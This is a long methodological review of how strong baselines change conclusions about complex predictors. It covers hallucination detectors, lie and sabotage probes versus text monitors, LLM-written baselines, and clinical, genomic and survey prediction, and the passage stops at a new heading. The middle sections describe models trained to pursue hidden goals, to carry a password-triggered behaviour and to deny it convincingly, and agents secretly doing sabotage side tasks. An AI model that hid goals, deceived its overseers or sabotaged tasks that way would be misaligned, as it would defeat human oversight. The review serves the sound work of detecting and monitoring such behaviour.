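A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false. Many hallucination detectors need no labelled examples and rely on signs of uncertainty. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) compared such detectors with answer length on three sets of factual questions, using answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

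They tried the length of one answer, the mean length of ten sampled answers, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. GPT-4o mini judged which answers were correct. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged over the three question sets.

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.753 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.721 |
| **Mean length** | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.717 |
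| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 | 0.710 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 | 0.709 |
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 | 0.688 |
| **Length of one answer** | 0.671 | 0.693 | 0.682 |
| **Spread of lengths** | 0.751 | 0.610 | 0.681 |

Janiak and colleagues write that length can "rival or exceed" detectors like semantic entropy. For semantic entropy, their figures support the weaker claim, that length can rival it. Mean length equals semantic entropy in one of the six combinations of model and question set, beats it by 0.007 in another, and does worse in the other four. It does well against the rest of the detectors, beating three of them on average and nearly matching a fourth.

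Choosing the best length measure after seeing the results would make the baseline look stronger than it is. The spread of lengths is the best of the three measures on Llama and the worst on Mistral, and nobody could have known that in advance. Mean length needs the same ten sampled answers as semantic entropy, so only the length of a single answer takes almost no extra computation.

The paper's most quoted figure is a performance drop of "up to 45.9%" when the judge replaces ROUGE, an older way of labelling answers. The figure is for perplexity on Mistral's answers to one question set, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That drop of 0.268 is 31% of the starting value, and the 45.9% comes from dividing it by the final value instead. Comparing the scores with chance, which is 0.5, is more informative than either percentage. Perplexity started 0.352 above chance and ended 0.084 above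 it, losing about three quarters of its advantage.

ROUGE measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer, and researchers usually label an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. The reference answers are short, so a long answer gets a low score even if it is correct. In one set of Mistral's answers, every answer over 100 tokens scored below 0.3. To show the effect of length, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers. Four repetitions raised a detector's AUROC on one question set from 0.852 to 0.964, although they added no information.

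When ROUGE supplies the labels, a length baseline can succeed by predicting a fault in them. With the judge's labels it still reaches about 0.7, because the wrong answers were longer on average. A detector could legitimately use that difference, but the difference could easily disappear. A detector that relies on length would constantly flag answers from a model trained to write long, careful ones. Several of the more complex detectors may have the same weakness, as Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. Comparing only answers of similar length would show how much of Eigenscore's performance remains.

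In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that a simple measure of text similarity detected hallucinations almost perfectly on widely used benchmarks because of how those benchmarks were built. When they evaluated 22 detectors on 12 models under conditions that removed these artefacts, most of the established detectors fell close to chance. The consistent exceptions were two probes trained on labelled activations from the upper layers, one of them Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own.

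### Asking a language model

Wang and colleagues' prompted baseline did far better on HarmBench than the probes trained on other datasets. The models could evidently tell harmful requests from harmless ones when asked, but the probes failed to extract that distinction from the models' activations. Wang and colleagues report the prompted baseline's results on only four datasets, which don't include the cleaned prompts or XSTest, so they don't show whether alarming vocabulary would mislead this baseline too.

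A prompted baseline takes more compute to run than a probe, because the probe reuses activations that the model has already computed. If the two perform equally well, the probe may still be the better choice for monitoring millions of conversations, but its developers should present its advantage as lower compute use rather than better detection.

The largest recent comparison is *Telling FIBS* (2026), by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled for whether the AI model states something it believes to be false. They then tested the probes on agents that had a harmless main task and, in some runs, instructions to complete a hidden side task as well. The probes had to flag the steps from when the agent began the side task.

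To get a score, Hollinsworth and colleagues inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after each action. They filled in the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and took the difference between the probe's scores for the two. The prompted baselines were language models that read the actions so far and gave the latest step a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

| Test environment | Best probe, AUROC | Best text monitor, AUROC |
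|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena (14 scenarios, 700 runs) | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena (628 main tasks, 3,140 runs) | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The best probe for the largest Qwen3.5 model and a monitor built on Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model, have similar AUROCs, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps. Most pairs of steps are easy to order, so even a large difference among the highest-scoring steps has little effect on the AUROC.

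Monitors based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which were among the strongest possible competitors, did worse than the best open-weight monitors because their providers' safety filters blocked too many of the requests. The filters are a real obstacle to using these models as monitors today, and they make the results weak evidence of how well the models can spot sabotage in text.

### Equal information

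The methods in that table also differ in their training and inputs. The probe was trained on 153,000 labelled examples, while the text monitors had no extra training. The monitors read the agent's actions but not its reasoning or its system prompt (the instructions at the start of its context). An agent's activations depend on its whole context, so the probe could benefit indirectly from instructions that the monitors never received.

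A comparison has equal information if both methods get the same inputs for each case and the same labelled examples to learn from. Without it, a gain can come from access to better inputs or from a better method. With S for a method's score on the test, the total gain of a probe over a text monitor splits into two parts:

S(probe) − S(monitor with text) = [S(monitor with text and internals) − S(monitor with text)] + [S(probe) − S(monitor with text and internals)]

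The first bracket is the gain from access, because the monitor stays the same and only its inputs change. The second is the gain from replacing the monitor with the probe. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) benchmark deception probes by the first kind of gain, which they call the black-to-white performance boost. Black-box methods see only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods can also access its internals.

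Aletheia's Quest, a competition in July 2026, produced a measurement of roughly this kind. Nineteen teams competed in separate black-box and white-box tracks. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes in a retrospective how its team built lie detectors for the competition. Its text-only method had a small language model answer the user's question, list the claims in the suspect model's reply, and judge whether the reply was honest. For the white-box track, the team added two internal signals to this method: the suspect model's preference for "no" or "yes" when asked whether its reply had been honest, and a probe that counted only in certain cases.

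| Validation data | Suspect model | Text only | With internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Nemotron | 0.976 | 0.987 |
| Iris | Qwen | 0.967 | 0.992 |
| Iris | Gemma | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| Notus | Nemotron | 0.923 | 0.905 |
| Notus | Qwen | 0.872 | 0.932 |
| Notus | Gemma | 0.859 | 0.871 |
| Mean | | 0.926 | 0.945 |

Internal access added 0.019 on average and made one of the six results worse. The team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day had a similar gap, scoring roughly 0.95 with text and 0.97 with internals. The organisers' prompted baseline reached only 0.758, so EleutherAI gained 0.168 from a better text method, almost nine times as much as it gained from internal access. If a white-box detector had been compared only with the organisers' baseline, its entire gain would have appeared to come from the activations.

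These are a competitor's own figures, measured on validation data that the team had used repeatedly to improve its method. EleutherAI also suspects that the data favoured text methods, because many of the lies were false statements about well-known facts, which another language model can check without any access to the suspect model.

Giving the baseline and the method equal information is useful even when both have access to the model's internals. David and Fomin tested whether a probe improves when text added after the user's message asks the model to classify the request. Adding any text also moves the point at which the probe reads the activations, so their baseline added a neutral sentence asking the model to read carefully. The classification request beat the neutral sentence in 38 of 52 comparisons, with a median gain of 1.8 AUROC points on Llama. Meaningless class labels, "A" and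 "B", did about as well as "malicious" and "benign". Even this baseline needed checking, because on one dataset the neutral sentence cut the AUROC from 83 to 63 points, which inflated the mean gain from the classification request.

For the agents in *Telling FIBS*, self-report is the baseline that comes closest to having the same information as the probe. The model gets the same question in the same context, and the score is the log-probability of an admission minus that of a denial. Self-report has access to all the text and needs no probe. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe flagged more side-task steps than self-report for each of the three largest agents in both environments. Differences in access alone cannot explain that gain, but the labelled examples used to train the probe could. Fine-tuning a text monitor on the same transcripts would be the natural way to test this.

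Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed. They cite studies in which probes did at least as well as text monitors, including one where the task was to predict from a model's reasoning whether its answer would be safe. They also count Parrack and colleagues' results as favorable to probes. But they cite one study in which white-box tools did not help an AI agent audit other models, and another in which probes failed to detect hidden goals.

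### Deception that leaves no trace in the text

All of these baselines depend on evidence in the text. The Deception Team at FAR.AI (2026), in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, argues that a model with a secret goal might always deny it, leaving no evidence in its outputs for a text monitor to find. A probe and a text monitor could then perform equally well on visible sabotage while only the probe detects hidden sabotage. If so, requiring every probe to beat a text baseline could lead developers to discard the only tool that works in the most dangerous cases.

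As an illustration, the team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question, and to convincingly deny having any such goal unless the user gives a password. The denials contain no evidence of the goal, but anyone who compared word counts in physics answers and other answers would find it immediately. Whether deception leaves a trace therefore depends on which text the monitor can read. A goal that never affected any output would do no harm, but a goal that affects nothing visible until it is too late is worrying, and this example doesn't test that case.

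A lie detector can score well using only the questions, even when every reply is the same. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and attached the same reply to all of them, a claim not to know the answer. The claim is a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the others. Three language models that judged the resulting conversations reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Scoring each question by whether another model, Qwen 3.5 9B, could answer it did better, at about 0.82. This score is an item mean computed from a single model, and it works because models tend to know the same things. A probe that scored 0.80 on this test would do slightly worse than this measure of how easy the question is, so its score would not prove that it had access to hidden beliefs.

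Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a test that also removes this cue. They compared two models that deny having the same hidden goal. The denial is a lie from one model and true from the other. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, but activations can differ even when the text is the same, because they depend on a model's weights as well as its context. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. This is good evidence for the objection's main point, that activations can contain information about lies that the text lacks.

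A text monitor is a weak baseline in that test because it would score about 0.5 by design, like the constant predictions in *Beyond Scores*. Self-report is a stronger baseline, and the probe had no advantage over it on the median. Across eight models trained to have hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.913 for self-report and 0.908 for the probe. So the models' denials were often less confident when they were false, and comparing two output probabilities was enough to detect this.

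Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on false statements by Chinese models about politically sensitive topics. All four kinds of probe scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. They assume a developer who has only Chinese models available, all of which might share the same bias and so miss the falsehoods. But they got their labels from Claude Haiku 4.5, which identified the falsehoods by reading the answers, so some monitors can detect them without a probe.

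Lies that leave no trace are hard to study, because researchers must know that a statement is a lie before they can score a detector on it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, call this a form of circularity. They trained 13 models to deny a hidden belief or behaviour in their answers after reasoning about it openly, which let them confirm that the models held the belief. They then tested how well four detectors separated lies from honest answers, using median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, where chance is 0.5). A probe like the one in Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* and a classifier based on output probabilities both scored at or near chance (0.50 and 0.52). A new probe scored 0.65, and a language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this last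 result is partly an artefact, because they had selected models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning.

Seven of the eight models with hidden goals in *Telling FIBS* come from Cooney and colleagues, so the two studies got different results from much the same material. Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more varied training data and larger probes, and they measured AUROC, which, unlike balanced accuracy, doesn't penalise a misplaced threshold. They also kept only lies that a monitor had recognised in the model's reasoning. In both studies, then, anyone who could read the reasoning could see the hidden lies, so neither shows how well a probe would detect a lie that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

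A probe's tie with a text monitor, or win over it, on deceptive transcripts with visible evidence is little evidence of how the probe does when the deception is hidden. Scoring the two kinds of transcript separately avoids this problem. Suppose that 90 of 100 deceptive transcripts contain visible evidence, and that a text monitor and two probes all flag those 90. If the first probe also flags the ten hidden cases, while the second probe and the monitor flag none of them, the first probe has an overall recall of 100% and the other two have 90%. The first probe's ten-point lead comes entirely from the hidden cases, where the baseline to beat is self-report rather than the text monitor.

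## How much care a baseline needs before it is a fair opponent

A prompted baseline's performance depends heavily on how much work went into it. In the lie-detection competition Aletheia's Quest, EleutherAI's detector with access to internals beat the organisers' prompted baseline by 0.187 but EleutherAI's own text-only method by only 0.019. A paper could accurately report either margin as the gain over a text-only method.

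### Strength and simplicity

A baseline is simple if it takes few resources to run and is easy to understand. It is strong if it scores well. A word list written in five minutes is simple but probably weak. Weeks of adding features and adjusting settings can produce a strong baseline, but one too complex to count as simple. Despite its name, the ratio that Ellington and colleagues call simple baseline strength, (baseline − trivial) / (complex − trivial), measures only how well the baseline scores.

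If the trivial predictor scores 0.50, the baseline 0.80 and the complex predictor 0.85, the baseline's strength is 0.30/0.35, or 0.86, meaning that it achieves 86% of the complex predictor's improvement over the trivial one. Against EleutherAI's full detector, the organisers' baseline has a strength of 0.58 and the text-only method has 0.96. The text-only method is less simple, though, because it works in several steps that the team had refined repeatedly.

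The baseline in that example has a strength of 0.86, but the complex predictor still makes a quarter fewer errors, putting 15% of the pairs in the wrong order compared with the baseline's 20%. Strength also depends on the choice of trivial predictor. In one of Ellington and colleagues' tasks, predicting how chemicals change gene activity, the trivial predictor's output has a correlation of 0.86 with the truth, and the published method reaches 0.97. A baseline that reached 0.95 would have a strength of 0.79, but if the trivial score were zero, its strength would be 0.98.

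### Baselines that a language model wrote

Ellington and colleagues tested how strong a baseline can be with almost no human effort. For each of their 36 published tasks, they gave Claude Opus 5 the training data, the test inputs and a task description, but not the test answers. Claude made five independent attempts at each task. In each attempt, it could write one script and run it once, for at most 30 minutes, on four processors without internet access or pretrained models. The baseline's strength on a task is the median of the attempts that produced a score.

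The baselines' mean strength was 85.7%, well below the median of 95.5%, because they did badly on a few tasks, including the six where their strength was below 50%. In all six, the inputs were raw sequences, descriptions of molecular structures or coordinates of atoms, rather than ready-made tables of features. But the baselines nearly matched the published method on several other tasks with the same kinds of input, so the input type can't be the whole explanation.

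The baseline's results on the 12 tasks where it equalled or beat the published method are more impressive because the published methods may have been tuned far more. For one genomics task, the published score is the best of 488 configurations the original researchers tried, while Claude had a single run. The clinicians in Grove and Meehl's review likewise had an advantage and failed to win.

Ellington and colleagues may also have made the baselines look stronger than they were by leaving failed attempts out of the medians. Of the 180 attempts, 23 gave no score, 22 of them because of ordinary programming bugs. Counting the failed attempts as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median at 95.5%. A zero is arguably too harsh, since a researcher with a second run would have fixed most of these bugs quickly.

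A more awkward problem is that Claude could often see the score it had to match. The documentation it read included the published result for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. These scores don't reveal the test answers, and no script in the main experiment used them, but they could still have influenced how ambitious a method Claude chose. In a separate experiment, Claude did not read the documentation and got the paper's text with most of the reported scores masked. Four tasks appear in both experiments, and the results agreed on three of them, so the visible scores probably mattered little. Nobody can rule out that Claude also saw the papers or datasets during training.

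On the fourth task, predicting finger forces from neural recordings, the baseline's strength fell from 1.01, which matched the published method, to 0.15, barely better than predicting a constant. It fell because the masked documentation lacked the sentence saying to use a separate decoder for each person and each direction of movement.

By comparison, extra computing time made a modest difference. Ellington and colleagues tested this on nine tasks, four of them from the main set.

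| What Claude could do | Mean strength |
|---|---|
| Run one script for up to 30 minutes | 0.88 |
| Run one script for up to 150 minutes | 0.88 |
| Submit the best of five 30-minute scripts, chosen by validation score | 0.90 |
| Revise the script over ten rounds | 0.92 |
| Revise the script for five hours | 0.96 |

None of the differences from the first row is statistically significant with only nine tasks. The last two rows are also not strictly comparable with the first, because Claude could read the published scores only in the later runs. In two of the five-hour runs, it used them to estimate how well its submission would do.

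### Are these baselines still simple?

The instructions asked Claude for a "reasonable" baseline rather than a simple one. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a library for neural networks. Gradient boosting fits many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The trees can represent curves and interactions between features, so more than half of these baselines are flexible models.

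Boosted trees are simple to use. They run in minutes on an ordinary computer, and a researcher can use them without inventing anything. But nobody can read a prediction off hundreds of trees as they could from a four-variable formula. If a new neural network only ties with boosted trees, that is good evidence that the new architecture was unnecessary, but not that the outcome follows a simple rule, because the trees may have fit the same complicated pattern as the network.

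Which baseline to use therefore depends on the claim. Someone who claims to have invented a better learning method needs to beat the strongest standard method, however flexible it is. To show that a model's behaviour depends on complicated interactions, a researcher needs to beat a good baseline that cannot represent interactions. Ellington and colleagues' median of 95.5% bears mainly on claims about better learning methods.

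### When one feature is too few

A baseline that is too weak produces the opposite error. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used a survey that has followed children born in large American cities around 2000. They predicted 484 outcomes at age 15, such as school suspensions, household income and how often the teenager ate breakfast, from data collected between birth and age nine. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The benchmark was a regression on the single feature with the strongest linear association with the outcome in the training data.

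Accuracy here is measured by R², which is 0 for predicting the average every time and 1 for perfect prediction. Skill, a term from weather forecasting, is the winning model's R² minus the benchmark's. The median R² over all outcomes was 0.03 and the median skill was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median skill was only 0.06.

Two outcomes stood out with skill of about 0.3, and both measured the teenager's height. The benchmark used the child's sex as its only feature. Cantrell and colleagues then manually added a second feature, the child's height percentile at age nine.

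| R² for height at age 15 | Sex only | Sex and height percentile at age nine | Winning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured by the interviewer | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Reported by the teenager | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

With average height as the trivial predictor, the second feature raises the baseline's strength from 0.53 to 1.00 for measured height and from 0.51 to 0.95 for reported height. The thousands of models had mostly learned that tall nine-year-olds become tall teenagers, although a comparison with only the one-feature benchmark might have suggested that they had found something intricate about growth. Cantrell and colleagues examined only these two outcomes in this way, so we don't know whether other outcomes with unusually high skill have an equally simple explanation.

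The same survey had already been used in the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Participants had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions of six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. The best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four.

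The benchmark in that competition used four variables that a domain expert selected. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, marital status and education. The fourth was the outcome itself, or a closely related measure, recorded at age nine. This benchmark did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others. The comparison slightly favored the winners, because Salganik and colleagues used the same data to pick the best of 160 entries and to score them.

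An earlier measurement of the outcome is the kind of feature that explained the height result. Weather forecasters use one too when they compare a forecast with the assumption that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. For a new version of an AI model, the equivalent would be the previous version's result on the same item. Using it requires no new measurements if the evaluator has kept the records, and it could be a much stronger baseline than the average over a mixed group of older models.

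### Gene perturbation

Several other fields have seen similar results. Ellington and colleagues cite two studies. In a re-evaluation of recommendation systems, simpler methods could often outperform six of the seven neural approaches whose results were reproducible. In a study of long-term forecasting, one-layer linear models beat elaborate neural networks on nine datasets. Research on gene perturbation shows especially clearly how the choice of baseline produced the original gains.

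In a perturbation experiment, biologists raise or lower the activity of one or two genes in a cell and measure how the activity of all the others changes. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced a neural network that predicts these changes. For single genes whose perturbation was not in the training data, the paper compared GEARS with a baseline that predicts no change, a model that spreads effects through an inferred network of genes, and an older neural network called CPA. GEARS did better than all three. Foundation models, which are large networks trained on data from millions of cells, came later, and the developers of two of them, scGPT and scFoundation, claimed that their models could also predict the effects of perturbations.

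Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared GEARS, CPA and five foundation models with a baseline that predicts the effect of perturbing two genes by adding their separate effects. If perturbing gene A raises a third gene's activity by 2 units on a logarithmic scale and perturbing gene B raises it by 1, the baseline predicts a rise of 3 when both are perturbed. The baseline uses no data from experiments on pairs, while the neural networks had trained on 62 pairs. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the baseline on the other 62 pairs.

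For single genes that no model had seen perturbed, one baseline predicts the average result of all the perturbations in the training data. This is the item mean again, with perturbations in place of models and measured genes in place of questions. None of the networks that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues could test on this task consistently beat it, or a somewhat more elaborate linear model. The average is about as simple as predicting no change, but it is a much better baseline because it includes whatever response most perturbations share. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suspect that some earlier comparisons were too easy. CPA was not designed for unseen perturbations, and the linear model in the scGPT comparison seems to have predicted no change for all of them.

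Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues might have had the reverse problem in their own comparison, by testing weak versions of the neural networks. They ran the networks mostly on default settings and limited fine-tuning to three days. To guard against mistakes, they asked the networks' developers to review the code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made the results worse, so the team kept the original version. They did little tuning of the linear model either, using the same size and penalty for every dataset.

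They used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but *Systema* covers ten and also reports that simple averages perform about as well as established methods. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) describes another simple method that beats the best neural networks. However, a later review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, points to newer benchmarks with measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

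The better baselines also helped show what works. A linear model first trained on a separate set of perturbation experiments consistently beat all the other approaches. The data mattered more than the architecture, which would have been hard to notice in a comparison of neural networks alone.

### Clinical prediction

Medicine provides evidence from many comparisons at once. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) collected 282 comparisons between logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and machine learning methods such as random forests and neural networks. They checked each comparison for five problems:

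- unclear or biased testing of the models
- automatic selection of variables for only one of the two methods
- different handling of continuous variables such as age
- different sets of variables
- a correction for rare outcomes on only one side

The 145 comparisons that passed all five checks showed no average difference between machine learning and logistic regression. In the 137 that failed at least one, machine learning was ahead by 0.34 on the logit of the AUROC. If logistic regression scores 0.80, that lead puts machine learning at about 0.85, a gain many researchers would be glad to report. The confidence interval for the comparisons that passed runs from −0.18 to 0.18, which would put machine learning between 0.77 and 0.83 against the same 0.80, so a small average gain or loss is still possible.

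The most common fault in the 71 studies reviewed was in the testing. Some researchers had chosen variables or settings using all the data, including the part they later tested on. A flexible method probably gains more from this leak because it has more ways to fit the test cases. Many of the regressions could also have been built more carefully. Only seven studies clearly examined whether the regression needed curves instead of straight lines, and 63 did not mention interactions between variables.

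The pattern is strong evidence that unfair comparisons favoured machine learning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a stronger baseline. None of the five checks covers whether both methods received the same amount of tuning, and for the most common algorithms, it was unclear in at least half of the studies how the settings had been chosen. The average also hides differences between problems. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, a later viewpoint article, argues that no method is best everywhere and that the gains from machine learning on tabular clinical data are inconsistent and depend on the dataset.

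### The objection that a baseline can always win

Developers whose predictors keep losing to improved baselines could complain that there is always another baseline to beat. A critic can add a feature, then an interaction, then a better learning algorithm, and stop as soon as the baseline wins. Cantrell and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they looked for outcomes with high skill and then added a feature by hand. One feature was enough, but if they had needed 40 and a neural network, the "baseline" would have been another complex predictor.

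The critic may also win by luck. Suppose 20 versions of a baseline all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and their measured scores vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the 20 will score about 0.84 on average, enough to beat a complex predictor whose true AUROC is 0.83. In practice, the scores of versions tested on the same items tend to err in the same direction, so the effect is usually smaller. Holte's upper-bound variant, which picks the best one-attribute rule using the test answers, overstates a baseline's performance in the same way.

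Most of this is harmless for someone who only needs a good predictor. If the improved baseline also wins on fresh data, they should use it, whatever it is called. The objection matters when the comparison is meant to show whether complexity was necessary. In that case, the best reply is to settle three things before anyone sees the test results.

The researchers write down the baseline's family, meaning which inputs it may use and what kind of model it is, such as a logistic regression on at most four features. The Fragile Families benchmark used the same three facts about the mother for every outcome, plus the nearest earlier measurement. Fixing these choices leaves little room for adding features until the baseline wins.

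Researchers also set the tuning budget, which is how many versions or hours each side gets. Ellington and colleagues' results for different amounts of computing time suggest that a modest budget produces an informative baseline. Reporting the baseline's score at two or three budgets would show whether it was still improving when the researchers stopped tuning.

Ellington and colleagues choose the final version on validation data, which are separate from both the training data and the test data. In their main experiment, the attempt with the best validation score had a mean strength of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a typical attempt and 0.93 for the attempt that was best on the test. Choosing without the test data therefore captured most of the benefit of having several attempts.

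The complex predictor must also be chosen without using test scores. Cantrell and colleagues divided their families into five parts. For each part, they chose the best model using only the other four, then scored it on the part left out. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did worse than the one-feature benchmark, even though the benchmark was among the candidates. If they had chosen by test score, the chosen model could never have done worse than the benchmark, and the winning models would have looked better than they were on hundreds of outcomes.

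Choosing a baseline in advance guards against bias but doesn't make the baseline strong. The one-feature rule was the same for all 484 outcomes, and it still gave a misleading result for height. Someone who knows the problem has to ask what an obvious competitor would use. If a critic thinks of a stronger baseline after the results are out, the fair response is to test it on new data. Cantrell and colleagues could do this with their two-feature model, since they have held out half of the families so far and plan to run their final procedure on that half once.

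### What counts as equal tuning

Equal tuning is hard to define. A neural network may have a dozen settings that matter and a logistic regression only one, so the same number of trials covers the regression's options far more thoroughly. Equal computing time also favours the faster method, because many more versions of it can be tried. Hours of human work are even harder to count. Cantrell and colleagues spent hundreds of hours preparing their data, but that work also helped the benchmark, which used the same prepared data.

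Exact equality between a method and its baseline matters less when the baseline has the advantage. If a probe beats a text baseline that had ten times the probe's tuning budget, that is stronger evidence for the probe than a win on equal terms. If the baseline had the smaller budget and lost, the result doesn't show whether the method or the extra tuning made the difference.

A probe can easily get more tuning than the prompted baseline it is compared with. A team that tries a probe on each of 40 layers with five penalty settings has tested 200 versions, perhaps without thinking of it as tuning. If the same team writes one prompt and uses the first threshold that comes to mind, it has tested one version of the baseline. The comparison then favours the probe, even if both methods have the same information. The team could remove much of this advantage by trying a few dozen prompts on the validation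 data it used to choose the layer, and by setting both thresholds on that data too.

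## When flexible learners beat simple baselines

A flexible learner such as a neural network beats a simple baseline on some problems and loses on others, even when both have the same information and equal tuning. In AI evaluation, which one wins has depended mostly on how many models the evaluators had already measured and how closely the next model resembled them.

### What ability and difficulty leave out

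An extra term in the Rasch model can stand for everything that a model's ability θ_i and an item's difficulty β_j miss:

log-odds of success = θ_i − β_j + γ_ij

The term γ_ij is the interaction between model i and item j. It is positive when the model does better on the item than its ability and the item's difficulty suggest, as a model trained mainly on code might do on a programming question. A flexible learner can fill in missing cells better than a well-estimated Rasch model only by estimating some of these interactions, so it has no advantage if they are all zero.

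Interactions between models and items are difficult to estimate because there are so many of them. With 60 models and 1,000 items, a Rasch fit estimates 1,060 abilities and difficulties from 60,000 results. But there are also 60,000 interactions, and the only direct evidence about each one is a single 0 or 1. A learner therefore has to assume that many interactions have a common cause, such as skill at coding, and work out from the results which items depend on it.

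Suppose half of the measured models were trained heavily on code and have an 80% chance of solving a certain item, while the others have a 40% chance. With six measured models, three of each kind, the difference between the two observed success rates has a standard error of about 37 percentage points, nearly as large as the true difference of 40 points. With 60 models the standard error falls to 12 points, and with 600 to less than 4. Adding items to the benchmark would not help unless the learner could identify which of them resemble this one.

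The possible gain also varies with the data. For coding agents, Ge and colleagues' additive model came so close to its upper bound on hidden cells that modelling interactions could add little. In the repeated survey that Ahn and colleagues analysed, by contrast, interactions between people and questions made up most of the stable variation, but the language models captured only a small part of them.

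A flexible learner can also beat a simple baseline because it has an input the baseline lacks, rather than because it is flexible. Giving a simple method the same input shows how much of the gain comes from that input.

### Predicting a benchmark score from 50 items

Benchmark prediction means estimating a new model's score on a whole benchmark from its results on a small part of it. The simplest method is to average the model's results on a random sample of items. If the model solves 70% of the benchmark, an estimate from 50 items will be off by about five percentage points on average. More elaborate methods use the results of earlier models to choose informative items, to turn the new model's results into a better estimate, or both.

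Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), a different team from the one behind *Beyond Scores*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. Each benchmark had results for at least 84 models on every item. In each of 100 random splits, they treated three quarters of the models as already measured and the rest as new, and gave each method only 50 results per new model. They call this interpolation because the old and new models come from the same population.

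One of the methods is hardly more complex than the sample average. It draws 50 items at random and fits a linear regression to the old models, with the 50 results as inputs and the full score as the output:

predicted score = w_0 + w_1·y_1 + … + w_50·y_50

The sample average is the special case where w_0 is 0 and every other weight is 1/50. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The penalty keeps the weights small, which matters when there may be only 63 old models to estimate 51 weights from.

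The table shows the average error in percentage points and the change from the sample average. The last two columns come from a second test, in which the new models were stronger than all the old ones. Zhang and colleagues averaged the percentage changes over benchmarks, so the changes shown don't exactly match the ratios of the average errors.

| Method | Error, similar models | Change | Error, stronger models | Change |
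|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with ridge regression | 2.7 | −42.1% | 12.8 | +185.5% |
| One random sample, with ridge regression | 2.9 | −37.2% | 13.6 | +203.3% |
| Items and weights optimised together | 3.0 | −36.1% | 8.2 | +86.0% |
| AIPW | 3.3 | −30.4% | 4.0 | −12.6% |
| GP-IRT, the earlier leading method | 3.3 | −29.9% | 4.7 | +5.1% |
| P-IRT, a simpler version of GP-IRT | 3.5 | −25.0% | 5.1 | +16.1% |
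| Lasso, a regression that selects its own items | 3.6 | −22.0% | 16.6 | +280.8% |
| Principal component analysis | 3.7 | −21.4% | 14.9 | +225.3% |
| Cluster centres, with linear regression | 3.6 | −21.1% | 13.4 | +211.2% |
| Cluster centres, weighted average | 4.9 | +4.4% | 5.6 | +22.4% |
| Average of one random sample | 4.8 | | 4.6 | |

When the new models were similar to the old ones, ridge regression on a random sample of items beat every method from earlier work. Choosing the items carefully added little, as trying 10,000 samples and keeping the best by cross-validation reduced the error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points.

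The regression probably gets much of its advantage from correcting for samples that are too easy or too hard. Suppose the old models average 62% on the sample and 58% on the whole benchmark. The sample overstates their scores by four points, and it probably overstates a new model's score by about as much. Correcting for this requires only the old models' averages, with no interactions. None of the 11 methods makes only this correction, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 37% depends on fitting a separate weight to each item.

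### New models that are stronger than the old ones

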